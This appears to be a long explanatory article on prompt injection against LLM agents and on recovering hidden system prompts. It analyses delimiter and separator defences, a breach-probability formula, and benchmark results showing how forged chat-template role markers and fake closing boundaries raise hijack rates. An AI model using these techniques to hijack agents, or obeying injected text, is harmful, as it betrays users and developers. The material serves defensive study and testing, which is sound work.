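# Predictable prompt structure, prompt injection and the recovery of hidden system prompts

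## How an agent's prompt is put together, and where an injection enters

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if the software's developer had written it. The attack is possible because developers write instructions, join them to outside material, such as a user's message or a web page, and send everything to the model as one prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the fault lies in treating the model's answer as if a firm boundary separated the developer's instructions from the outside text, when current models enforce no such boundary.

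The developer's instructions are the system prompt. Users normally cannot see it, and recovering it from the application's behaviour is a separate attack called prompt extraction. This attack is connected to prompt injection because most applications join instructions and outside text in a fixed pattern, and an attacker who discovers the pattern by trial and error can write text that fits it. Researchers disagree about how much this helps the attacker and how much a developer gains by hiding or varying the pattern.

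### From a user's text to the model's input

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only job is to summarise what users send it. In this literature, an agent is a language model together with parts such as planning, memory and tools. A user sends the agent a paragraph on making hamburgers that ends with a request to drop that topic and explain salad instead.

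The agent's code starts from a stored instruction, which tells the model that the user's input lies between two marker strings, called separators, and that it should disregard any instructions it finds there and write a summary. The code fills in the separators where the instruction names them, wraps the user's paragraph in the same two separators, and adds the wrapped paragraph after the instruction. Wang and colleagues call this prompt assembling. It produces a single string containing the developer's sentences, a separator, the user's sentences, and another separator. The salad request is now part of that string, in the same language as the developer's instruction, and only its position and the separators set it apart.

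A chat template then adds a second layer of formatting. According to *Chat templates*, in the documentation of Hugging Face's widely used model library, a conversation starts as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. The template converts the list into one sequence, with control tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. A tokenizer then replaces each piece of text with a number. Willison (2023) points out in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* that the input is then literally a list of integers, and any difference between instructions and user input has been flattened into it.

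Agents that use tools keep adding to the list. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a controller program builds the model's context from the user's prompts, the interaction history, the tool calls and the tool outputs. OpenAI (2025) gives a complete example in its guide to the format of gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (which anyone may download and run). A user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model produces a call to a weather function. The software runs the function, then sends the model the developer's instructions, the question, the model's own reasoning, the call, and the function's output as one more message. The weather data is harmless, but if the function had fetched a web page, whoever wrote that page would have written part of the model's prompt.

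Databases once had a similar problem with programs that built queries by joining strings. A visitor could type a fragment of query language into a name field, and the database would run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the data separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, drew this parallel and wished for a model interface that separated instructions from data in the same way. One variant of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, already accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters, but injection through the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current models. According to David C, this is because a model only predicts the next token from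 the text so far and has no separate operation for executing an instruction.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a three-part proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models of this type. First, because instructions and data share one internal representation, the model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from. Second, the attention mechanism brings untrusted text into the computation that decides what the model does. Third, finite training cannot guarantee the same behaviour across the infinitely many ways of phrasing one request. The result covers models without an enforced separation of control and data. It rules out guaranteed prevention but leaves open whether a well-chosen layout makes attacks rarer.

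### Two layers of structure, and which of them can be secret

People who write about "the prompt template" often mean one of two different things.

The application template is the developer's pattern for joining instructions, user input and retrieved text. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) describes it as a fixed skeleton with a slot that a templating engine fills at run time. The study uses the Handlebars engine, which is the default prompt format in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building LLM applications.

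The model's maker sets the chat template, and even models built from the same base model can have different ones. Hugging Face shows two such models that mark a user's turn with different tokens. A model performs drastically worse when given the wrong tokens, so a developer cannot replace the template's tokens with private ones.

The roles in a chat template also determine which instructions should take priority. OpenAI's format has five roles, and when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. In this format, the "developer" message holds what most people call the system prompt, and the "system" message holds settings such as the date and the reasoning effort. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) states the intended rule for tools, which is that the model should treat their output as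 information and never as commands.

Only the application template can usefully be kept secret. The chat template of an open-weight model is public, since it ships with the model and the model does not work properly without it. The provider of a closed model applies the format on its own servers and may choose not to publish it, but many customers share that format, and no single developer can change it after a leak. An application template sits in the developer's own code, so the developer can change it at any time. It may still be easy to guess if its role markers are of a kind that developers commonly write by hand. Rashidi tested several such kinds, including Markdown headings, angle-bracket tags and plain labels with a colon.

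In practice, applications also merge the layers. Rashidi models a common arrangement in which the application writes a whole conversation, including role markers, as one string and sends it as a single user message. The developer's instruction then has the same priority as any turn that an attacker forges inside the slot.

A developer can still defend a prompt whose chat template is public, because the characters of a role marker don't have to be encoded as the marker's special token. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that those characters can reach the model as six ordinary fragments or as one reserved token, which appeared at every genuine turn boundary in the model's later training. Both versions look identical in a log. The attacker chooses the characters,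 but the server's operator controls how they are tokenized and can defend at this point without keeping anything secret.

Ye and colleagues raise the possibility that the markers of both layers matter less than is usually assumed. They trained classifiers on models' internal states to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, and found that the models relied largely on the text's style. The models treated text written in the style of a user as user text even when the tags around it marked it as tool output. If this holds generally, an attacker can make some progress without knowing the layout.

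### Direct and indirect injection

Public discussion of the attack grew quickly in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence and instead followed instructions in that sentence. The next day, Willison proposed the name prompt injection and explained that the attack mattered because people were building products on GPT-3 by joining a prewritten prompt to whatever a user typed. His post also contains an early case of prompt extraction, in which the output included a translation prompt. Days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to mentions of remote work, and users soon got it to output its initial instructions.

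Perez and Ribeiro published the first systematic measurements that November in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). They distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model print a chosen text, from prompt leaking, where the attacker makes it print its own instructions. Their best attacks against 35 application prompts, on the strongest GPT-3 model they tried, hijacked the goal 58.6% of the time and leaked the prompt 23.6%.

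In that study, Perez and Ribeiro also varied the delimiter, a run of characters that the attacker puts before the rogue instruction. Hijacking succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with no delimiter, 52.2% with four characters, 58.6% with ten and 56.4% with twenty. The attack was general-purpose and did not depend on learning each application's template, so even in 2022 it helped to add something that merely looked like a boundary. The models tested are very old, and the percentages are little guide to current ones, but it still matters whether an injected boundary matches the application's own or only looks plausible.

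Both of these early attacks are direct, meaning the attacker types into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker writes text that the application later reads on someone else's behalf. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate who never uses the system directly hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it.

The salad request in the summarising agent's prompt is a direct injection if the user wrote it, and an indirect one if the user copied the paragraph from a website where a stranger had planted it. The assembled prompt may be identical in both cases, but different people see the reply. A direct attacker can send a hundred variants and read every answer, while the candidate with the doctored CV gets no answers, or perhaps only an invitation to interview. Probing for the layout is therefore mainly open to direct attackers, and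 to indirect attackers who can open an account on the same product and rehearse there. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and advises operators to log failed tool calls as a possible sign of its early stages.

Researchers measure indirect injection mostly with two benchmarks. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, built from 17 tools that a user might call and 62 that an attacker might want called. Some of the injected instructions are meant to cause direct harm, and others to steal data. Zhan and colleagues count a case against the agent if it calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool response. AgentDojo runs complete tasks over many turns and checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. According to Invariant Labs, which helped build it, AgentDojo has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing an email account or booking travel, and 629 security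 test cases. It has no fixed set of injections, so researchers can add new attacks as defences change.

Percentages on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, since calling a tool is only a step towards a goal. Both report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that this figure ignores what the user sees. Some hijacked agents report the injected action in their final reply, which gives the user a chance to respond, while others return a normal answer without mentioning it. Both benchmarks are also limited on the question of layout, because the hostile text is already in place when the test begins. They can measure how well a given text works, but not how the attacker came to know what to write.

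### How text can appear to close a boundary

Wang and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit a known separator. In their example, an application puts the user's text inside curly brackets and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. An attacker who knows about the brackets can write a message that contains a closing bracket, then an instruction, then an opening bracket. Once the template adds its own pair around the message, every bracket has a partner, and the attacker's instruction sits outside all of them, where the developer's own words would normally be.

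A forged closing bracket makes the model more likely to treat the instruction after it as the developer's, but doesn't guarantee it. A programming language's parser has a fixed rule that a bracket ends a passage, whereas a language model has only learned from text that words after a closing bracket usually don't belong to what came before. The genuine brackets are no more binding, so a model may also follow an instruction placed between them.

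*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) lists template escape, the manipulation of formatting or delimiters, as one recognised class of attack, and the imitation of earlier dialogue turns as another. Willison's 2023 post shows why the two need separate treatment. A training course presented in partnership with OpenAI had recommended delimiters as a protection, with a summariser as its example. Willison defeated the example by typing the delimiter into the input. He then named two obvious fixes, stripping the delimiter from user input or generating a random one for every request. The next attack in the post used no delimiter. It supplied what looked like a finished summary, followed by a new task, and the model took up the new task. This is one demonstration on a 2023 model, but the problem applies to any scheme of secret delimiters, because changing the delimiter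 does not weaken an attack that doesn't use it.

### The case against fixed assembly

Two years later, Wang and colleagues developed the random separator into a full defence, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which draws a new pair of separators from a list for each request. They argue that if an agent uses the same prompt structure for all requests, an attacker can try different inputs, observe the responses and gradually infer how the agent builds its prompt, which makes the system significantly easier to break. They support the defence with a formula for the chance of a breach and with tests on four models.

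Those tests do not include an attacker who does the inferring. They send the defended agent 1,200 attack texts of twelve known kinds, collected from earlier research and varied. The argument about predictability thus needs support from elsewhere, and it is really three claims:

1. Knowing the layout helps an attacker.
2. An attacker can infer the layout by probing the application.
3. Varying the layout protects the application.

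To test whether knowing the prompt's layout helps an attacker, an experimenter has to compare an attack that matches the layout with an equally forceful one that does not. Comparing it with an attack that has no boundary is not enough, given Perez and Ribeiro's results with generic delimiters.

Trying to discover a prompt's layout by probing is similar to trying to extract the system prompt, but an attacker might recover the gist of the prompt without learning its separators. The summarising agent's instruction names its separators, so a word-for-word copy of the instruction reveals the separators too. If they change with each request, the copied ones are out of date by the next message.

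A fair test of randomization would compare random separators with a fixed separator that resists attack equally well. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling both randomizes its separators and selects them for resistance to attack, so a good result could come from either the randomization or the selection.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. An attacker's ability to infer the prompt's layout hardly matters if matching it gives little advantage. If matching it helps a great deal but probing never reveals the layout, keeping one fixed layout secret would be enough.

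Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from their different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) assumes the most knowledgeable attacker, who knows the legitimate instruction and the prompt format in full, including the numerical values of the defence's special tokens, but cannot change those values.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can imitate | Where studies assume it |
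|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the application | Boundaries and phrasings that look plausible anywhere | Perez and Ribeiro |
| The model family | The chat template's role markers, or the model's style of reasoning | Zhan and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| The application template | The developer's kind of separator, or the list from which the application draws | Rashidi; the stronger attacker in Wang and colleagues |
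| The exact text of this request | Everything, including the separator now in use | *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* |

With a fixed template, an attacker who has the template knows the exact text of each request, apart from what other people type into it. With random separators, the attacker can't tell from the template which separators a request contains, and any protection the randomness itself gives comes from that uncertainty. Wang and colleagues' stronger attacker knows the list of separators but has to guess which pair the agent drew, even though they call this attacker "whitebox", a word that usually suggests complete knowledge.

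## What probability models say a secret boundary is worth

Wang and colleagues turn this guess into a formula. Let n be the number of separators on the agent's list, counting each opening and closing pair as one. The attacker, who has the list, picks a separator and writes an injection that closes that particular boundary. The pick is right with probability 1/n, and Wang and colleagues assume that the injection then always succeeds. With probability (n − 1)/n the pick is wrong. The injection may still work, and the chance of this is the breach probability. Some separators resist better than others, so the formula uses the average over the list, p. Adding the two routes gives the attacker's total chance of success, P:

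P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

If the list holds a single separator, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so an attacker who knows the separator will certainly succeed. Wang and colleagues calculate P for two longer lists. With 100 separators and a mean breach probability of 5%, P is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.95%. With 1,000 separators and a mean of 1%, P is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or 1.099%.

The second figure is less than a fifth of the first, but the longer list has little to do with that. The formula can also be written as P = p + (1 − p)/n. The length of the list appears only in the last part, so extra separators push P down towards p and never below it. Putting other values into the formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out:

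| Separators on the list | P if p is 5% | P if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | 5.095% | 1.099% |
| No limit | 5% | 1% |

With p at 5%, increasing the number of separators from 100 to 1,000 lowers P by less than one percentage point. Keeping 100 separators and reducing p to 1% lowers P by almost four points. Wang and colleagues name both goals, call lengthening the list the easy one, and focus on lowering p. They use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best separators and generates variants of them. They ended up with 84 separators and a mean breach probability of at most 5%, for which the formula gives a P of about 6.1%.

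Some injections succeed even when the attacker can't guess the boundary, which sets a floor on the attack success rate. In a later experiment, *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) generated a new 96-bit marker for each request, making a correct guess practically impossible, but one disguised payload still succeeded in 38 of 100 attempts on Llama 3.3 70B.

The value of p also depends on the attacks used to measure it and on the instruction that names the separators. Wang and colleagues measured it with variants of 20 strong attacks and kept the separators that did best against them. The 5% therefore describes those attacks, and choosing the best performers on a small test tends to overstate how well they work. When they changed only the wording of the instruction, the success rate on GPT-3.5 ranged from 21% to 95%. A developer who copies the list of separators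 but writes a different instruction can't assume that the 5% still applies.

### An attacker who does not have the list

For an attacker who doesn't know the list, Wang and colleagues drop the 1/n term, which leaves ((n − 1)/n) × p. This looks like a mistake, because (n − 1)/n was the chance of guessing wrong, and an attacker without the list guesses wrong practically every time. The result should be p. The published formula would be correct only if the attacker still guessed right one time in n and those attacks always failed.

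With 100 separators and p at 5%, the published formula gives 4.95% instead of 5%, which hardly matters. But with one separator it gives zero, which implies that a single fixed separator would stop every attack as long as it stayed secret. The result also rises with n, so a longer list would make the application slightly weaker, although Wang and colleagues recommend a longer list against both kinds of attacker.

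If the answer is simply p, it does not depend on the length of the list. Against an attacker who knows nothing about the separators, one fixed secret separator protects a request as well as one chosen at random from a thousand of the same quality. Randomization begins to help when the attacker has learned something, such as the list or the separator used in an earlier request, but the formula does not include how easily that happens.

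### Repeated attempts

The formula covers one attempt, but a direct attacker can make many. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^k. Wang and colleagues do not take this step, so the following figures are an extension of their result. At 5.95% per attempt, the attacker's chance of success is about 46% after 10 attempts and 95% after 50. At 1.099%, the figures are about 10% and 42%. With unlimited separators and p still at 5%, the ten-attempt figure would fall only from 46% to 40%.

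It is fair to assume that guesses are independent, because the agent draws a new separator each time and a failed guess gives no information about the next draw. If an application instead picked one separator from a known list of 100 and kept it, an attacker could cross off each failure and would be certain to succeed by the hundredth attempt, assuming a right guess always works and a wrong one never does. With a new draw from the same list each time, the chance of success by then would be about 63%. The difference matters more after the first success, because a fixed separator keeps working on every later request, while the attacker has to guess a redrawn one again.

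Treating breach attempts as independent is a poor assumption, because whether a payload works depends on its wording, the language model and the task, which mostly stay the same between attempts. Suppose the breach probability is 5% because one of twenty payloads always works and the other nineteen never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it fifty times still has a 5% chance of success, while one who tries all twenty is certain to succeed. A real attacker who reads the replies and revises the payload may need fewer attempts than one who works through a fixed list.

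In published measurements, the success rate of repeated attacks levels off well below what independent attempts would give. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. VentureBeat took figures for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, from the system card Anthropic published in February 2026. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

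Neither test involved separators, and Anthropic has since released newer models, but the curve still shows that later attempts achieve less than the first few. This is because the average includes both easy and hard targets, and the first few attempts break the easy ones. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. So the 46% and 95% are probably too high for an attacker who keeps sending the same text, and may be too low for one who learns from the replies.

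### Secret designs and replaceable keys

Cryptographers have faced a similar question about what to keep secret. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher system should not need to be kept secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This is because secrets leak, and people can replace a leaked key quickly, whereas a leaked design may be built into every device that uses it.

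A hidden application template is a secret design. Every request uses it, and after a leak the developer has to notice the leak, rewrite the template and test the application again. A separator drawn for each request is closer to a key, since the method can be public and a leaked separator is soon out of date. Wang and colleagues follow this principle by giving the stronger attacker both the method and the list of separators. But one separator out of 84 is a very small key, with about 6.4 bits of uncertainty, and is easier to guess than a two-digit number. An old separator also becomes valid again whenever the agent redraws it. Dorzhiev and Liu set out to remove this weakness with markers that never repeat.

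Unlike a cryptographic key, even a 96-bit marker has to appear in the prompt for the language model to read, so the model can repeat it. When Dorzhiev and Liu sent a payload that asked for the boundary strings, the model disclosed them in every trial. The disclosed marker was useless for the next request, but other parts of the prompt stay useful to an attacker for longer. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) argues that random delimiters do not prevent disclosure of the developer's instructions if the model treats a request to reformat or encode them as a legitimate task.

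### Randomized languages in older software

Security researchers tried the same idea on ordinary programs twenty years earlier, to stop attackers from getting a program to run their own machine code. Instruction set randomization scrambles the program's legitimate instructions with a random key, and the computer unscrambles each one before running it. The attacker's code was never scrambled, so unscrambling turns it into nonsense and the program usually crashes. Keromytis's 2009 retrospective, *Randomized Instruction Sets and Runtime Environments*, describes the random choice as a key that makes authorised code compatible with one particular instance of the system.

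*SQLrand* (Boyd and Keromytis, 2004) applied this to SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The tool adds a random number to every SQL keyword in the developer's query templates. If the number is 123, "select" becomes "select123". A proxy between the application and the database recognises only keywords with the right number, removes the number and passes the query on. When a visitor injects ordinary SQL, its keywords lack the number, so the proxy rejects the whole query.

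SQLrand blocked a known attack on phpBB, a bulletin board program, but its key leaked during the test. By default, phpBB showed the user any SQL query that returned no records. A rejected query returned none, so the page displayed the query with the key in it. SQLrand's proxy kept the key out of the database's error messages, but it couldn't control what phpBB printed. Boyd and Keromytis concluded that randomization still requires good coding practices.

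A longer key doesn't help much if an attacker can guess it in pieces. Sovarel, Evans and Paul attacked instruction set randomization this way in *Where's the FEEB?* (2005). A 32-bit key has more than four billion possible values, too many to try over a network, so they guessed one byte at a time. For each possible value of a key byte, they sent a one-byte instruction scrambled with that value. A wrong value usually crashed the process handling the request, which closed the connection. The right one let the server reply before anything went wrong. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the four bytes of the key took at most 1,024 attempts, plus some extra to rule out false positives.

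To attack versions of the defence with much longer keys, Sovarel and colleagues wrote a small virtual machine that could run a worm (a program that spreads by itself) once the attacker knew only 100 bytes of the key. Recovering enough of the key to infect a server took about six minutes.

The attack needed a server that kept using the same key after crashes, an attacker who could tell a crash from a normal reply, and a way to confirm part of the key without knowing the rest. A fixed separator likewise lets an attacker accumulate knowledge from one request to the next. Using a new separator for each request removes most of this advantage, but if the separators come from a fixed list, an attacker can still make progress by collecting them. A language model's reply is also a less reliable signal than a closed connection, because an injection can fail with the right separator or succeed with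 a wrong one.

### When a wrong guess still works

The comparison with SQLrand fails on that last possibility. SQLrand's parser rejects any query containing a keyword with the wrong number, so p is zero for attacks that need to inject keywords, and security depends on keeping the key secret. A language model has no such check, so it processes a wrong separator as more text and continues to the instruction after it.

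*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how inexact a forged boundary can be and still work. Unlike ordinary prompt injection, the attack disguises planted text as trusted data rather than as an instruction. For example, the model may mistake part of an email's body for a second email from a colleague. The data was in JSON, a common format that marks its fields with quotation marks and braces. The forgery fooled GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of cases when it used quotation marks that a parser would have read as plain text, and in 38.8% when it used dollar signs instead.

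The other assumption to check is that a right guess always succeeds. If q is the chance of success after a right guess, the formula becomes P = p + (q − p)/n, and Wang and colleagues' version is the special case where q is 1. Keeping a single separator secret lowers the attacker's chance of success by q − p, so secrecy doesn't help if a right guess is no more likely to succeed than a wrong one.

Choi and colleagues measured this gap on six models by adding a nonce, a random string the attacker cannot predict, to the data an agent reads. On web pages the nonce replaced the number that identifies each button or link, and in JSON it became part of each field's name. They tested forgeries with the right nonce, a wrong one and none. *StruQ* (2024) earlier compared attacks that used the models' real delimiters with attacks that used others, on two small models without its defence. *LTBD* (2026)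 covers a defence that trains the model to recognise four special delimiters, and in its strongest test the attacker has full knowledge of them.

| Test | Success with a wrong boundary, or none | Success with the right boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Web page elements, Choi and colleagues | 0% | 60–100% |
| JSON field names, Choi and colleagues | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| Undefended Llama-7B, *StruQ* | 29% (unrelated delimiters) | 96% |
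| Undefended Mistral-7B, *StruQ* | 71% (unrelated delimiters) | 90–96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with learned delimiters, *LTBD* | 0.00% | 0.48% |

Only the web page test comes close to the formula's assumptions. In that test, the nonce works like a key. If its six characters are lower-case letters and digits, it has more than two billion possible values, and the attacker has almost no chance of guessing it.

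The JSON result is harder to explain. Before the nonce was added, the forgeries worked in 31% to 43% of cases. If the nonce's secrecy had stopped them, forgeries with the correct nonce should have regained much of that success, but they regained almost none. Choi and colleagues had also told the models to trust only fields with the correct nonce, but these forged fields had it. Something about the new format other than the nonce's secrecy evidently helped.

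In the *StruQ* tests, using the real delimiters helped the attacker, but unrelated ones still worked 29% of the time on one model and 71% on the other, so secrecy could not have reduced the risk below those rates. An attacker's guess also didn't have to be exact. Most delimiters that differed from the real ones in a small detail, such as capital letters or a missing colon, succeeded about 90% of the time. The real delimiters came from the models' own training, so the figures are better evidence about chat templates than about separators that a developer invents.

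In *LTBD*, by contrast, the attacker knows everything about the boundary and gains almost nothing. The protection comes from the numerical representations the model learned for the genuine delimiters, which an attacker can't reproduce by typing the same characters. Training included the same kinds of forgery as the test, so the 0.48% result may not hold for a new kind.

A secret nonce also protects only the decisions that depend on it. When Choi and colleagues tried the defence in a complete agent, 28.7% of their attacks still succeeded, compared with 49.1% without it. Many of the successful attacks added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in a transaction history. The entry had the wrong nonce, but the agent's task was to add up the whole list, and it counted the false payment.

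## Experiments on how much a matching layout helps an attacker

Researchers have measured how much more a correct boundary helps an attacker than a wrong one most thoroughly for chat templates. Everyone who runs a given model uses the same role markers, so experimenters can give the attacker the right markers, the wrong ones or none and compare the results.

### One instruction in different wrappers

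Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, hid instructions in the results that tools return to an agent. Their baseline attack was an attention-grabbing sentence followed by the instruction, all in plain text. They then kept the wording and added role markers from the target model's own chat template, so that part of the tool result looked like a system message and a user message. Averaged over six open-weight models, the plain-text attack succeeded 5.18% of the time on AgentDojo, and adding the markers raised this to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the rate was 15.13% without the markers and 45.90% with them. A longer version that imitated a whole conversation reached 52.33% on InjecAgent.

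Those averages show that markers help, but generic delimiters already helped Perez and Ribeiro's attacks in 2022. To find out whether the attacker needs the right markers, Chang and colleagues wrapped the same instruction in the templates of other models. The results on InjecAgent were:

| Target model | Plain text | Its own template | Other models' templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.0–0.3% |
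| GPT-oss | 0.2% | 14.1% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Llama-4 | 50.1% | 79.3% | 14.0–40.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.6% | 67.3% | 9.7–53.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 8.6% | 39.4% | 3.0–35.8% |
| Grok-2 | 16.4% | 16.6% | 1.1–12.8% |

GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the clearest case. It carried out identically worded instructions more than half the time when the markers were its own and almost never with any others. If its template had been secret and impossible to guess, this attack's success rate would have been about 57 percentage points lower.

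On Meta's Llama-4, plain text already worked half the time, and every borrowed template did worse. An attacker who didn't know the format would do better to leave the markers out, so knowing it raised the success rate by 29 percentage points over plain text. On xAI's Grok-2, knowing the format gave no advantage. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because Grok-2's template separates turns only lightly and has no strong role markers. That can't be the whole explanation, because on AgentDojo the same template raised the success rate on Grok-2 from 6.2% to 19.3%.

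An attack can also succeed with markers that are similar but not identical to the target model's. Kimi-K2, from Moonshot AI, followed instructions in Qwen-3's markers 53.7% of the time, and Qwen-3 followed those in Kimi-K2's markers 35.8% of the time. Chang and colleagues compared models' internal representations of the templates and found that a borrowed template worked better the more closely it resembled the target's own. Near-copies of the real delimiters also worked in the *StruQ* tests.

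On AgentDojo, each model's own template again worked better than every borrowed one, but the borrowed ones often worked better than plain text. GPT-oss followed the injected instruction in 0.3% of cases with plain text, 10.8% with Qwen-3's markers and 51.4% with its own. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to AgentDojo's more complex environment.

### When the attacker does not know the model

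The makers of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro do not publish their chat templates, so Chang and colleagues attacked these models with templates from open models. On InjecAgent, Qwen-3's markers raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% on GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use formats similar to those of open models, especially open models from the same company. For example, the markers of OpenAI's GPT-oss raised the success rate on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1% against OpenAI's GPT-4o.

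However, a template from a related model doesn't always work better than one from an unrelated model. On InjecAgent, Grok-3 followed instructions 50.9% of the time when they were wrapped in the markers of Google's Gemma-3, but only 19.7% of the time when they were wrapped in those of its own predecessor. On AgentDojo, five of the seven borrowed templates did worse than plain text against Gemini-2.5-Pro. An attacker who can't test the templates could easily pick one that makes the attack weaker.

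The attacker can use several templates at once instead of choosing one. Chang and colleagues combined the markers of all six open models in one text and tried it on Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4. It worked better than plain text on all three, and the results varied less than with a single template picked at random. The mixture always included the target's own template, so the test covers an attacker who doesn't know which model the application uses but has it on a shortlist. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the attacker gets one guess per attempt, but this text contains six. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore protects an application much less than the single-template results suggest.

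*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who knows nothing about the agent's format but can query the agent and refine the injected text. An automated search over variations on open models' templates reached an average success rate of 79.76% on AgentDojo, across seven agents built on closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. This shows that an attacker with enough queries may not need to know the format. It doesn't show that the final text matched the hidden format, because the search keeps any text that works.

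Chang and colleagues also tested damaged markers. The attack still beat plain text on the three models they tried when they altered 10% of the characters at random. Replacing the characters with near-identical ones from other alphabets almost eliminated the advantage, and the rate fell from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen-3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on GPT-oss. These look-alikes change both the characters and the tokens the model receives, so the test can't show which matters. They ran the models through hosted services, where they could not see how the text was tokenized.

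### Identical characters, different tokens

Zhan and colleagues separated characters from tokens by serving the models themselves, which let them choose how each forged marker was tokenized. They prepared each attack in four versions:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, does this by default, even inside a tool result.
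- **Split:** the same characters reach the model as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers stay reserved, but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are cut into smaller pieces, until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as the split version.
- **Plaintext:** the injection has no markers and names the roles in plain words.

The matched version controls for tokenization. Splitting the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens to a prompt, and an unusual division of text into tokens can change a model's behaviour by itself. The matched and split versions have the same characters and the same number of tokens, and differ only in whether the markers are reserved. Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of the reserved tokens as the difference between the two versions' success rates. They ran 400 direct-harm and 400 data-stealing cases from InjecAgent three to five times per model, and accepted a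 difference only if it was statistically significant in every run.

| Model and attack type | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Matched minus split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 points |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 points |
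| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 points (not significant) |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the matched version always came within 1.7 points of the reserved one. On three of the four model families, the reserved tokens added 39 to 66 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, an attacker without the reserved tokens would have done better with plain text than with split markers.

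The differences were smaller when Zhan and colleagues ran complete tasks on AgentDojo, where the attack succeeded less often to begin with. Over 409 pairs of user and injected tasks, the reserved tokens raised the success rate by 10.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. In a separate test on banking tasks, splitting the markers cut the success rate on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%.

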